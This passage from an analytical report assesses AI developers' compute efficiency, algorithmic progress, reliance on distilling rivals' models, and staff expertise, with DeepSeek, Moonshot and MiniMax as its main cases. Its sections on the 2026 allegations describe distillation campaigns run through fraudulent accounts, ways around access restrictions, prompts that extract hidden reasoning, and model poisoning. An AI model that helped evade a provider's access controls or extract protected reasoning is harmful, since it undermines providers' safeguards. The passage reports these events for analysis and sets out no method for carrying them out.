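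The study also left out ten reasoning models, the type that includes o1 and R1, because it had no data on the compute they use while answering. Nearly all leading developers have since adopted this type of model, so an analyst can't expect the published equation to give a meaningful factor for a 2026 model such as Kimi K3. The method still applies, but analysts need to refit it to recent models and account for their reinforcement learning.

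The largest omission is the compute used for experiments, failed runs, synthetic training data and unreleased models. Denain and Wu (2026) estimated its size for three companies in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, written for Epoch AI. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their research spending on compute when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of training the models each company released, and compared the results with an earlier estimate for OpenAI.

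| Developer | Period | Compute for research and development | Final training runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | about $480 million | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | about $27 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | about $32 million | 22.6% |

The shares are uncertain, because Denain and Wu had to assume that chips cost $1.50 to $3.00 an hour and ran at 15% to 35% of their peak speed in pre-training. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%. Final runs make up a larger share of the operations performed than of the money spent, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

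Even so, an analyst who compares only final training runs can badly misjudge the gap between two developers. On these figures, OpenAI spent 15 times as much as MiniMax on final runs but 35 times as much on research compute as a whole. Developers also find better methods through experiments, so a high efficiency factor may result from experimental compute that the formula leaves out. In that case, a rival with equally good staff but fewer chips could not match it.

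Denain and Wu looked for signs that followers need fewer experiments because they can learn from the leaders' results. If so, followers should spend a larger share of their compute on final training runs. MiniMax fits this pattern, at least when its video models are included, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. Three companies are too few to settle the question.

### How fast the whole field improves

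Methods improve every year, so an efficiency factor is relative to a particular date. A developer that is twice as efficient as others were a year ago may be less efficient than they are now. This progress is usually measured by how many times less compute a developer needs each year to reach the same capability. Most estimates are between 3 and 10, with very wide error ranges.

Prices are the easiest evidence to get. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given benchmark result fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. After restricting the data to open models, to reduce the effect of competition on prices, and removing the fall in hardware costs, it attributed a factor of about 3 a year to better methods. This estimate covers the cost of running models, which may not fall at the same rate as the cost of training them.

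Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used residuals. They combined 38 benchmarks into one capability score and assumed that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here b stands for the quality of a model's methods and data. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within each generation, Meta had trained models of several sizes by the same recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among the best models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. The factor is 4 with k from the second Llama generation and 20 with k from Llama 3.1. Including statistical error widens the range to between 1 and 50.

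Another approach is to find the model that has reached each level of capability with the least compute so far, and measure how quickly this minimum falls. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the AI safety institute MIRI, uses this method to estimate the figure in its title, which is an average weighted by the analyst's judgement. A single pair of models can distort such a calculation. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which came out a month after xAI's Grok 4 with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. If compute requirements fell that much every month, progress would be 5¹², or more than 200 million times, a year.

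| Source | Improvement per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| *The Price of Progress* | 3 times | not stated |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI | 60 times | not stated |
| Epoch AI, overall guess including later training stages | 10 times | 2 to 50 (80% interval) |

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an online essay, also cites a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that algorithmic progress is about 4 times a year. The period effects in the secret-sauce study imply a similar rate of between 3 and 4 times a year, based on a 7.5-fold improvement between two periods whose midpoints are about 20 months apart. However, nearly all of that improvement came between the first and second periods, and none between the second and third. This may be partly because the study excluded reasoning models.

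The widely quoted figure of 3 times a year comes from a 2024 Epoch AI study that assumed all developers had equally good methods at any given date. This flaw matters especially for comparing rivals, because the differences between their methods are what an estimator wants to find out. The study's lead author has since conceded, in Epoch AI's review of the subject, that the assumption is false and that the true rate could be several times slower or faster.

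An efficiency factor may also change with scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) retrained small models with and without the main inventions of the past decade. Most inventions saved less than half the compute, and together they cut it by a factor of 7.9, not the 21.7 expected from multiplying the individual gains. The major exception was the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Its advantage over its predecessor grew with compute, from 8 times the efficiency at a modest level of performance to 29 times at a better one. Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to the compute of a typical notable model of 2023, which was far less than the largest models used. At that scale, they attributed 88% of the gains (on a logarithmic scale) to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and training text.

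If they are right, a factor measured on a rival's small models may not hold for a training run a hundred times larger, and developers with more compute benefit more from the same inventions. But Epoch AI points out that the extrapolation extends about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. When Mertens and colleagues tested whether the value of extra compute had risen over time, they found small increases that could have been due to chance.

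All this uncertainty affects what an analyst can conclude from a lag. While a rival is catching up with the leader's old model, the leader's effective compute keeps growing:

gap in effective compute = (yearly growth in compute × yearly progress in methods)^(lag in months / 12)

An eight-month lag can imply that a rival uses its compute very well or poorly, depending on how fast methods improve. Gundlach and colleagues cite a figure of about 4.1 times a year for growth in the training compute of notable models. If methods also become 10 times as efficient each year, an eight-month lag corresponds to a gap in effective compute of (4.1 × 10)^(8/12), or about 12 times. A rival with a tenth of the leader's compute is then slightly less efficient than the leader. If methods become only twice as efficient each year, the gap is about 4 times and the same rival is 2.5 times as efficient as the leader.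 If they become 50 times as efficient, the gap is about 35 times and the rival is less than a third as efficient.

### Whether skill can make up for less compute

The main evidence that compute determines performance at the frontier comes from comparing the best models at the start and end of the period covered by the secret-sauce study. Meta's Llama 2 70B scored 30% in 2023 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored 85% in early 2025, a rise of 2.5 in log-odds. The top model's compute grew about 5,000-fold over that time, which added 2.9 according to the regression. Shared progress added 0.7 and the difference between the two developers added 0.3. Differences between the individual models subtracted 1.3, mostly because Llama 2 had scored well above Meta's norm for its compute, while GPT-4.5 fell somewhat short of OpenAI's. Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute explains 80% to 90% of performance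 at the frontier, with estimates of 77% for Llama 2 and 88% for GPT-4.5.

The result depends on a very uncertain estimate of GPT-4.5's compute, which OpenAI has not published. The study uses an outside estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, about 60 times Epoch AI's speculative figure for GPT-5. If the estimate is ten times too high, compute still accounts for 2.1 of the 2.5, so this error alone would not overturn the conclusion.

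DeepSeek V3 is a more serious problem for the finding that compute matters most. The researchers repeated the analysis without the outside estimates, which left V3 as the best model in the sample, at 73%. They got the same result, but the contributions in their table do not add up to the stated total, and the calculation uses an apparently inflated compute figure for V3. Counting only active parameters, V3 used about four times as much compute as Llama 2, which accounts for roughly 0.5 of the 1.8 rise in log-odds between the two. Better methods, better data and help from other models would have to account for most of the rest. This is only one pair of models, but its compute is the best documented.

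The two sides are partly answering different questions. Over two years in which compute grew a thousandfold or more, compute was bound to be the main factor. Two rivals at the same date differ much less in compute. Ten times the compute adds 0.79 in log-odds, while a single developer's models at the 90th and 10th percentiles of efficiency are about 1.3 apart. A small developer's very good model can therefore beat a disappointing one from a developer with ten times its compute, though the small developer would find it much harder to do this with every release.

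Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether developers can regularly keep up with the leaders using a tenth of the compute. A gap of that size is realistic, since Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on training models in 2025, according to press reports that Epoch AI collected, while MiniMax and Z.ai together spent about $360 million on research compute over slightly earlier periods. Efficiency improvements narrow such a gap only if they help the smaller developer more, so a tenfold gap remains when both sides adopt the same improvement.

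A developer can gain on the leaders by inventing better methods than they do. A developer with few chips has more reason to try, because it has more to gain from a risky idea that saves compute and less to lose if a small training run fails. DeepSeek, for example, found a way to reduce the memory that a model needs while answering. But many ideas work in small models and fail in large ones, so testing them takes compute. Epoch AI also notes that the Transformer and reasoning models came from Google and OpenAI. This is weaker evidence than it seems that inventing methods takes a lot of compute, because these companies had more researchers as well as more chips, and the original ideas may not have needed much compute.

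Developers can catch up faster by copying. Academic researchers came fairly close to AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months and before its details were public. Their version scored about 80% on a measure of structural accuracy, compared with 90% for the original. DeepSeek released R1 four months after o1 and, if Epoch AI's speculative estimate for o1 is right, used a tenth as much compute. However, a follower still needs months for its own training run while the leader moves on, and leaders can copy too, most easily from open-weight models. Distillation favours followers more clearly, and Epoch AI guesses that it narrows the gap several-fold.

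It concludes that efficiency probably cannot make up for a full tenfold disadvantage, though it notes that the evidence is limited and a large breakthrough could change this. That seems about right for general capability at the frontier. A smaller developer has a better chance in a single field, such as mathematics, because it can concentrate its data and training there.

The compute gap may not stay tenfold. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure, which includes serving customers, reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and was growing about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. If a rival's budget only doubles each year, its efficiency relative to Anthropic's must also double each year to keep the gap in effective compute constant.

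## Separating a developer's own capability from what it takes from others

A high efficiency factor does not show whether a developer could repeat the result alone. If the developer relies on a rival's outputs, published research or stolen files, an assessor needs to ask what it could build in the next year without them.

### What would happen without the source

How far a developer would fall behind without an outside source depends on whether losing it would delay the developer once or slow it down permanently. Suppose a developer is six months behind the leader and keeping pace with it. If it loses its source and needs three months to build a replacement, it will be nine months behind after one year and still nine months behind after two. If it can only move at half the leader's speed without the source, it will be 12 months behind after one year and 18 after two.

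Opinions about Chinese developers span this range. In its April 2026 report *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must*, the House Select Committee on China claimed that China could not have a competitive AI industry without Western supply. It listed imported chipmaking equipment, restricted chips in foreign data centres, imported memory and stolen model capabilities. The claim is about losing all four at once, so it gives little idea of what would happen if only the copying stopped.

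Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access to distillation would set Chinese labs back temporarily, and would hurt independent companies more than large ones such as ByteDance that have plenty of their own data. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, also expects no great slowdown. Beren works at Zyphra, an American developer that itself trains on other models' outputs. He argues that American developers pay human experts to write out solutions, and that Chinese developers could do the same at home but find it cheaper to copy from models. The Center for a New American Security is less sure that a replacement is readily available, and its *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes China's industry for such expert data as relatively underdeveloped. The dispute is therefore partly about how quickly that industry could grow, which nobody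 has measured.

A developer that loses access to a rival's model keeps the outputs it has already collected. TechRadar's *Chinese military reportedly uses American AI models to train its defense systems* describes a review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. The review found that researchers linked to the military were training small models on the outputs of American models and running them locally. Those small models would keep working after a cut-off. Chinese developers can also train on one another's models, including any already trained on American outputs.

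### What distillation can and cannot transfer

Distillation began as a way to make a small model from a large one, as the policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) explained to a Senate committee. Today a developer typically sends many prompts to a stronger model, collects the answers and trains its own model to predict them. The stronger model can also generate practice tasks, remove errors from existing data or grade the weaker model's attempts. Its written reasoning is especially valuable. Many American developers hide it, but CNAS notes that carefully worded prompts can still extract it.

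Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, thinks copied answers help most when a developer enters a field in which it has little data of its own. His example, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, is a physics benchmark on which American developers are far ahead. A first set of good answers gives the weaker model a start, but the developer then has to produce and filter more data and train the model with extensive reinforcement learning.

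Reinforcement learning is much harder to copy, because a model learns from its own attempts at a task. Lambert writes in an earlier Interconnects article, *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, that producing those attempts takes most of the compute and that another company's model cannot supply them. The developer also needs varied practice tasks and reliable ways to check the answers. Beren adds that copied answers are not strictly necessary even to get started, since DeepSeek trained one version of R1's reasoning by reinforcement learning alone. That version was less efficient and behaved a little oddly. It also started from DeepSeek V3, which American agencies now say DeepSeek trained partly on copied outputs, so those outputs may have contributed to the result.

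Distillation doesn't always work. Lambert reports that researchers building fully open models have struggled to use the strongest models as teachers, and that a smaller one often works better. Distillation also doesn't limit a model to its teacher's level. Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet was for a time ahead of its larger Opus, which Lambert attributes largely to good distillation from unreleased versions of Opus.

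### The allegations of 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and harvested its models' outputs, according to Just Security. More detail came that month in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The company accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives these volumes:

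| Developer | Exchanges | Estimated tokens | Skills targeted, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 1.5 to 3.8 billion | Reasoning, grading answers, censorship-safe replies |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 130 to 325 billion | Coding and tool use |

CNAS cites an estimate that DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on example answers totaling 6.4 billion tokens. MiniMax collected 20 to 50 times that amount from Claude, while DeepSeek collected less than that amount. Lambert expected DeepSeek's share to have a negligible effect on its next model, but thought the other two developers' volumes could meaningfully improve theirs. The collection figures cover only what Anthropic detected.

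Anthropic linked the accounts to the companies through internet addresses, payment patterns and other technical data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders cannot inspect these records, but Anthropic is well placed to know who sent the requests and how many there were, because the traffic was its own. It does not know how much the answers improved the other companies' models.

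CNAS argues that it would be "a remarkable strategic error" for companies to run such campaigns if they brought no benefit. That is probably right, but the campaigns were cheap. At an assumed price of $15 per million tokens, MiniMax's would have cost about $2 million to $5 million, while the company spent $141 million on research compute in the year to September 2025. At that price, even a slight improvement could be worth the money. The outputs could still be important despite their low price, since human experts might charge far more for the same material.

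In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of using about 25,000 more fraudulent accounts (Caixin Global, *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds*, 2026). On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI published the US government's most detailed public statement on the subject, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies alleged that StepFun, Z.ai and the four companies Anthropic had accused had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

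The agencies also called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. They inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which is weak evidence because a large volume of copied text may do little to improve a model.

Some of the dates are also hard to reconcile. The agencies listed 12 models that DeepSeek had copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and later updated both R1 and V3, so the agencies may have meant the updates. But most of the listed models did not exist when DeepSeek trained the original R1. The list also omits o1, whose results R1 approached.

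The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published their joint report on 20 November, but an assessor should not count it as independent confirmation. The committees requested documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. These companies use Chinese models and know more about adoption than about how the models were trained. The chairmen cited federal investigations on the copying, and their sources included the September advisory. They also received classified briefings, which may have contained better evidence.

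The lawmakers were also concerned that American data-labelling companies supply training data to Chinese developers, as Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports. Even if such sales are legal, an assessor should ask what would happen if they stopped.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K3 is the most disputed case. In July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3. He said Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched between ways of accessing American models to avoid detection, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. The three agencies repeated the claim about Fable 5 in September.

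Several researchers doubt that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Fable 5, because of the timing. Anthropic published the system card for Fable 5 on 9 June, and Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Braden Hancock, a co-founder of the American company Snorkel AI, thought it almost impossible to train so strong a model on Fable 5 that quickly. Lambert also thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on Kimi K3, though it could help later models. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that other researchers complained there was no evidence for the claims. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told DW that much of Kimi's success came from the talent, infrastructure and resources behind it.

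The timing argument against copying is strong for Fable 5 but barely applies to the older models that the agencies also accused Moonshot of copying. Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 were all available well before Kimi K3. Some public evidence also points to Claude's influence. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that Kimi K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of the answers he analysed. Lambert says models pick up this habit by training on another model's text. Moonshot could have taken that text directly from Claude, but it could also have come from web pages or other developers' models.

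The Korea Times reported that Beijing rejected the September allegations as unfounded, said many AI companies use distillation, and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly. DeepSeek gave a more specific reply about R1 in 2025, telling reviewers at the journal *Nature* that the model had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI, though its base model had been trained on web pages that included AI-generated text.

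Moonshot probably trained on some of Claude's outputs and benefited from them. The public evidence does not show that those outputs explain most of Kimi K3's performance, and Lambert's description of how much work follows the copying makes it doubtful that they do.

### Signs of dependence and their innocent explanations

The best experiment would be to train the same model twice, with and without the copied data. CNAS points out that analysts don't have the Chinese developer's base model, its own training data, or the copied outputs, and that a full-sized run would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Small experiments are possible, and in Epoch AI's limited measurements, distillation improved models on particular benchmarks. For a rival's best model, though, an assessor has to rely on indirect signs.

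Uneven scores across fields may show where a developer had other models' answers to copy. Kimi K3 did much better on general benchmarks than on cyberattacks. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot trained mostly on Claude's answers, in which advanced attacks would be rare because Anthropic blocks such requests in its public models. But Moonshot may have used its limited compute to train skills that more customers pay for, which would produce the same scores. A block on cyber requests cannot explain why Kimi K3 is also weak in mathematics, as The Decoder reports in *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*.

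A drop on held-out tests is consistent with distillation, because a distilled model may copy the form of good answers without learning to handle unfamiliar problems. But as with V4 Pro, the drop could also come from harder held-out questions or from training on the public ones. Semafor compares public benchmarks to take-home tests, on which cheating is fairly easy. GPT-5.4 mini's similar drop does not show whether distillation is the cause, because developers often make their small models by distilling their own larger ones.

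When a rival's new skills repeatedly appear a few months after a leader's release, the timing may suggest that the rival is drawing on the leader's models. During MiniMax's campaign, Anthropic released a new model, and MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic also matched the campaign's timing to MiniMax's public plans. An assessor without access to such traffic sees only that one release followed another. That could also happen if both developers were working on the same published idea, or if the rival released a finished model earlier than planned because of competition.

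Technical papers are better evidence of skill, because a developer cannot get a network design or the software for a large training run from copied answers. Moonshot claims that Kimi K3's new architecture delivers 2.5 times more intelligence per unit of compute. Lambert judges from the Chinese developers' open research that their reinforcement learning systems are excellent. A developer that publishes nothing original may depend on others, or it may keep its best methods secret, as American companies often do. A developer that publishes original methods may also copy from others.

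The most informative results come from tasks for which no stronger model was available to copy. In September, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer found that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier, so Z.ai could hardly have collected its outputs in bulk. This suggests that Z.ai has considerable skill of its own. However, Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that the agencies also allege Z.ai had copied billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026, and some of that material may have helped indirectly. A weak result on such a task would be harder to interpret, because the first developer to attempt it might have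 done just as badly.

In September, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of passing some of their users' requests to Claude, The Korea Times reported. If a developer did this during an evaluation, the score would partly measure Claude's capability. Evaluators can rule this out by running the published weights on their own servers, as CAISI did with V4 Pro.

A sudden loss of access to American models would be the most direct evidence of how much a Chinese developer depends on them, but the next such loss may be hard to interpret. American developers are tightening their controls, and the limits on overseas computing took effect in November 2026. If Chinese releases slow down in 2027, an assessor will have trouble telling how much each change contributed. The copied material may also get worse before the supply stops, because the agencies have advised American companies to alter their answers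 to suspected copiers.

### Open publication and theft

Every developer learns from published research and open-weight models. Thinking Machines, an American developer, used outputs from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the first stage of fine-tuning its Inkling model, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. Unless the leaders stop publishing, an assessor can usually include what a rival gains from open publication in the forecast, because a leader cannot easily withhold published work from one rival alone.

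Distillation through fraudulent accounts breaks the provider's terms of use, but whether it is illegal is less clear. A Chinese intellectual property specialist told Caixin Global that neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation. In July, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face urged policymakers not to confuse ordinary model development with unauthorised copying. Some of these companies have an interest in the outcome because they profit from wide use of open models, and OpenAI and Anthropic have an opposing interest.

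A developer that steals a model's weights gains much more than one that copies its answers. The thief can run the complete model without knowing how to train one, and no provider can cut off its access. It can also see the probability the model assigns to every possible next token. Companies don't fully reveal these probabilities to customers, and having them makes distillation more exact. A test of the stolen model would greatly overstate the thief's own skill, but an assessor should still count the model among those the thief can deploy. The removal question then applies to the next version, which the thief would have to steal or build itself.

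Stolen trade secrets affect an estimate differently. Suppose only one of five plausible ways to solve a training problem works, and each takes two months to test. A developer trying them in random order needs six months on average, while one with a stolen note naming the right method needs two. The quick success makes the second developer look better at research than it is, and a similar problem will take it six months on average unless it gets another note. But it has still saved four months, and its staff have learned to use the method. Soviet atomic espionage gave this kind of help to a programme that also had able scientists.

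CNAS lists industrial espionage among the ways China tries to overcome its shortage of compute, but public evidence about its results is much thinner than the evidence on distillation. Andrew Lohn (2026) told a congressional commission that China's incentives are also mixed, because its government worries that foreign models carry their designers' views or hidden triggers. He added that code leaked from Anthropic included a routine for poisoning models built to copy its product. An assessor without access to secret intelligence should therefore allow for some theft when estimating how soon a rival could reach a given capability, but should not assume that theft explains every unexplained success.

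## Assessing the skill and experience of the staff

A developer that copies or steals from rivals still needs its own staff to do much of the work. An assessor can judge them in four steps: identify the people who do the core work, trace their training and past results, work out which scarce skills the developer has or lacks, and track who joins and leaves. DeepSeek is the best-documented case because it names its contributors and marks those who have left.

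### Identifying the core staff

Assessments of a developer's staff usually start with its technical papers. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025), a joint study by Stanford University and its Hoover Institution, covers all 223 people named on the five main papers that DeepSeek had published since January 2024. It calls the 31 people who contributed to all five papers the Key Team. Another 50 worked on four, and 22 on only one.

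Contributing to every paper shows long service, but not necessarily importance. Someone who joined in the summer of 2024 could not be in the Key Team even if they later led the work on R1. The R1 paper lists 18 of its 194 contributors as core, which is better evidence of importance to that project. Zegart and Johnston's text and table are inconsistent about which Key Team members were among the 18, so an analyst should take the names from DeepSeek's paper.

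Author lists also mix different kinds of work. The DeepSeek V3 paper lists 197 authors, of whom 148 worked in research and engineering, 30 labelled data, 17 worked in business and compliance, and two had mixed roles. Some developers give more detail. *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which describes a research agent made by the Chinese company StepFun, lists 25 people under research and data, 19 under evaluation and 17 under infrastructure. This shows who built the computing systems, but not who contributed most, because the names are in alphabetical order.

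A developer's author lists can grow without any hiring, because papers differ in which contributors they credit as authors. DeepSeek's lists grew from 86 authors in January 2024 to 156 in May, an increase of 81%, but the increase is only 12% if the January count includes another 53 people, mostly data labellers, whom that paper acknowledged without making them authors. Author lists also include people who have left and omit employees who never worked on a paper. DeepSeek had about 400 employees in 2026, so its lists probably cover a large share of its staff, while a company with thousands of employees may name only a small fraction of them.

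### Tracing training and past results

Zegart and Johnston looked up the 223 DeepSeek contributors in OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research publications. Each author's profile lists their papers, their citations and the institutions they named on those papers. Zegart and Johnston found profiles for 211 of the contributors and institutional affiliations for 201.

Of those 201, 197 had had at least one Chinese affiliation, and 111 had only had Chinese affiliations. Forty-nine had been affiliated with an American institution, 31 of them for just one year. Nine had stayed in the United States for at least five years, but only three of them still had an American affiliation. Institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences were the largest source of staff, with links to 53 contributors. On these figures, DeepSeek could keep recruiting most of the kinds of staff it has now even if the United States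 admitted no more Chinese students.

Zegart and Johnston also disputed the popular idea that DeepSeek had succeeded with novices. The median DeepSeek contributor had 249 citations and the median member of its Key Team had 501. The median was 338 among the 265 people listed as authors on OpenAI's system card for o1, a document on the model's safety and capabilities. Zegart and Johnston concluded that many of DeepSeek's central contributors were better published than their OpenAI counterparts. This comparison is biased towards DeepSeek because it sets a selected core team against everyone on OpenAI's list. DeepSeek's full pool had a lower median citation count than OpenAI's, though it was slightly ahead on the h-index, which rewards an author for having many well-cited papers.

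In June 2026 the Hoover Institution published an update that added the papers on DeepSeek V3.2 and V4.

| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Listed contributors | 223 | 356 |
| Contributors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only Chinese affiliations | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Any American affiliation | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |
| Median citations, all contributors | 249 | 681 |
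| Median citations, Key Team | 501 | about 1,200 |

The share who had only worked or studied in China barely changed, and the share with American experience rose slightly. The update gives the Key Team's earlier median as roughly 700 citations, but the original study gave 501, so the median's growth is uncertain.

The update's count of 31 people on all seven papers is also puzzling. The original Key Team was the 31 people listed on all of the first five papers, so the count could stay at 31 only if every one of them was also listed on both new papers. But Fuli Luo, one of the 31, is not among the researchers and engineers listed for V3.2. Either the definition changed or some names were matched wrongly.

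### Errors in the career records

Many people in China share the same name when it is written in Latin letters, so a catalogue can merge their careers. Zegart and Johnston counted Minghua Zhang among the nine DeepSeek contributors with long American experience, based on more than a decade at Stony Brook University in New York. But Stony Brook University's *Minghua Zhang* describes a climate scientist who arrived there in 1988 and became dean of its School of Marine and Atmospheric Sciences. DeepSeek's Minghua Zhang is almost certainly someone else. The senior professor's citations could account for much of the nine's average of 4,541.

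Other entries look doubtful too. The study describes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as moving repeatedly between China and the United States, but he earned both his degrees at Zhejiang University and then ran a hedge fund in China. It classes Bingxuan Wang, Peiyi Wang and Ruiqi Ge as having gone to the United States and stayed, but DeepSeek still listed all three as current team members in December 2025. It also lists a children's hospital and a fuel-cell company among the contributors' American employers.

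*Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark* (Zhao and Chen, 2025) tested how common such errors are. Among 900 Chinese scholars who had published in leading journals, 87 had more than one OpenAlex identity and 72 had none. OpenAlex also had the wrong publication year for 162 of the 463 papers checked, which matters when an analyst uses those years to date someone's stay abroad. Databases that separate authors only by surname and initial do far worse. *The myth of the academic superstar* (Harzing, 2026) found a "Y Wang" in one ranking who apparently published 40 articles a day.

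A record that merges two people can only add institutions, so it exaggerates foreign experience. Other errors understate it. A split record may hide an earlier career abroad, and a contributor who took a master's degree in California without publishing anything will appear never to have left China. The one-year stays are the least reliable, since a single misattributed paper can create one. OpenAlex's *When affiliation errors become a research security problem* advises analysts to treat a match as a lead and confirm it by hand, starting with the affiliation as originally written on the paper. For a core team of 31, this would take a few days.

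The update also lacked affiliations for 85 of the 356 contributors. The share of contributors with purely Chinese careers could therefore be anywhere from 41%, if none of the 85 had spent their whole careers in China, to 65%, if all of them had. The true share is probably closer to 65%, because the contributors without affiliations in the 2025 study had published little and were probably junior.

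Citations are a poor measure of recent skill. They take years to accumulate, so a brilliant new graduate may have almost none. They also increase as a result of the success that the analyst is trying to explain. After R1 became famous, everyone on its author list gained citations, including those who had labelled data, and the Hoover Institution accepts that this partly explains why the median citation count more than doubled. An analyst assessing the R1 team's experience should count only citations from before R1's release.

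These methods work less well for closed laboratories, which publish few technical details. Analysts can still use system cards, patents, conference talks and staff profiles on professional networks, but what they find depends heavily on what the employer allows.

### Judging which skills are scarce

Past results are the best evidence that a developer has a skill. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2024) states that DeepSeek never had to return to an earlier saved version of V3 during training. If that is true, its engineers could already keep a large training run stable in 2024. An assessor should also check whether the people who did the work are still there, because a developer can lose a skill it once had.

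Job postings are a second source, especially useful for developers that publish little. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, examined the openings at DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba in June. ByteDance wanted an engineer to speed up its models on Nvidia chips, and another who had worked with chips from the Chinese companies Huawei and Cambricon. MiniMax wanted people to help build its own data centres, and DeepSeek advertised a data-centre job in Inner Mongolia.

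An analyst cannot tell from a single job posting whether a developer lacks a skill, is adding to a strong team, is replacing someone who left or is preparing a project that may never start. Z.ai's advertisements mention an image model that it had already trained entirely on Chinese chips, so its search for people with similar skills does not mean that it has none. An advertisement posted repeatedly over several months is better evidence of a shortage, though the developer may just be offering too little money.

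The absence of a job posting is even weaker evidence. Wu and colleagues found nothing about renting foreign cloud computing, although IFP's estimates suggest that such rentals supplied nearly a quarter of China's AI compute. Developers have good reasons not to advertise work that might attract American regulators' attention.

The most widely quoted result is that American developers asked for 5.5 years of previous work on average, while Chinese developers asked for 1.6. This gap of 3.9 years depends partly on how the researchers treated postings that stated no experience requirement, which they describe in two different ways. In one account, they counted all such postings as zero years. In the other, they did this only for campus recruitment and left out the rest. When they counted only postings that gave a figure, the American average was still 5.5 years but the Chinese average rose to 3.4,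 reducing the gap to 2.1 years.

If the first account is right, fewer than half of the Chinese postings gave an experience figure (1.6 ÷ 3.4 ≈ 0.47). The 3.4 may be too high for Chinese hiring as a whole, because employers who would take a beginner have less reason to mention experience. The true difference probably lies between the two results. DeepSeek had only 47 openings, so the pooled figures are a poor guide to its hiring.

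Required experience is also not the same as skill. Reasoning models date only from 2024, so five years in software may be less useful than one year spent training such models. The stated requirements are minimums, and the people hired may have far more experience. The Chinese government pushes universities and employers towards campus recruitment, which accounts for nearly a fifth of the open engineering jobs at the Chinese companies. Wu and colleagues note that American employers who deliberately recruited this way might break the law.

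The two studies can both be right, because someone who has just finished a doctorate may have published ten well-cited papers without ever holding a job. DeepSeek's staff can therefore be strong researchers with little practice at running large systems for customers.

### Tracking arrivals and departures

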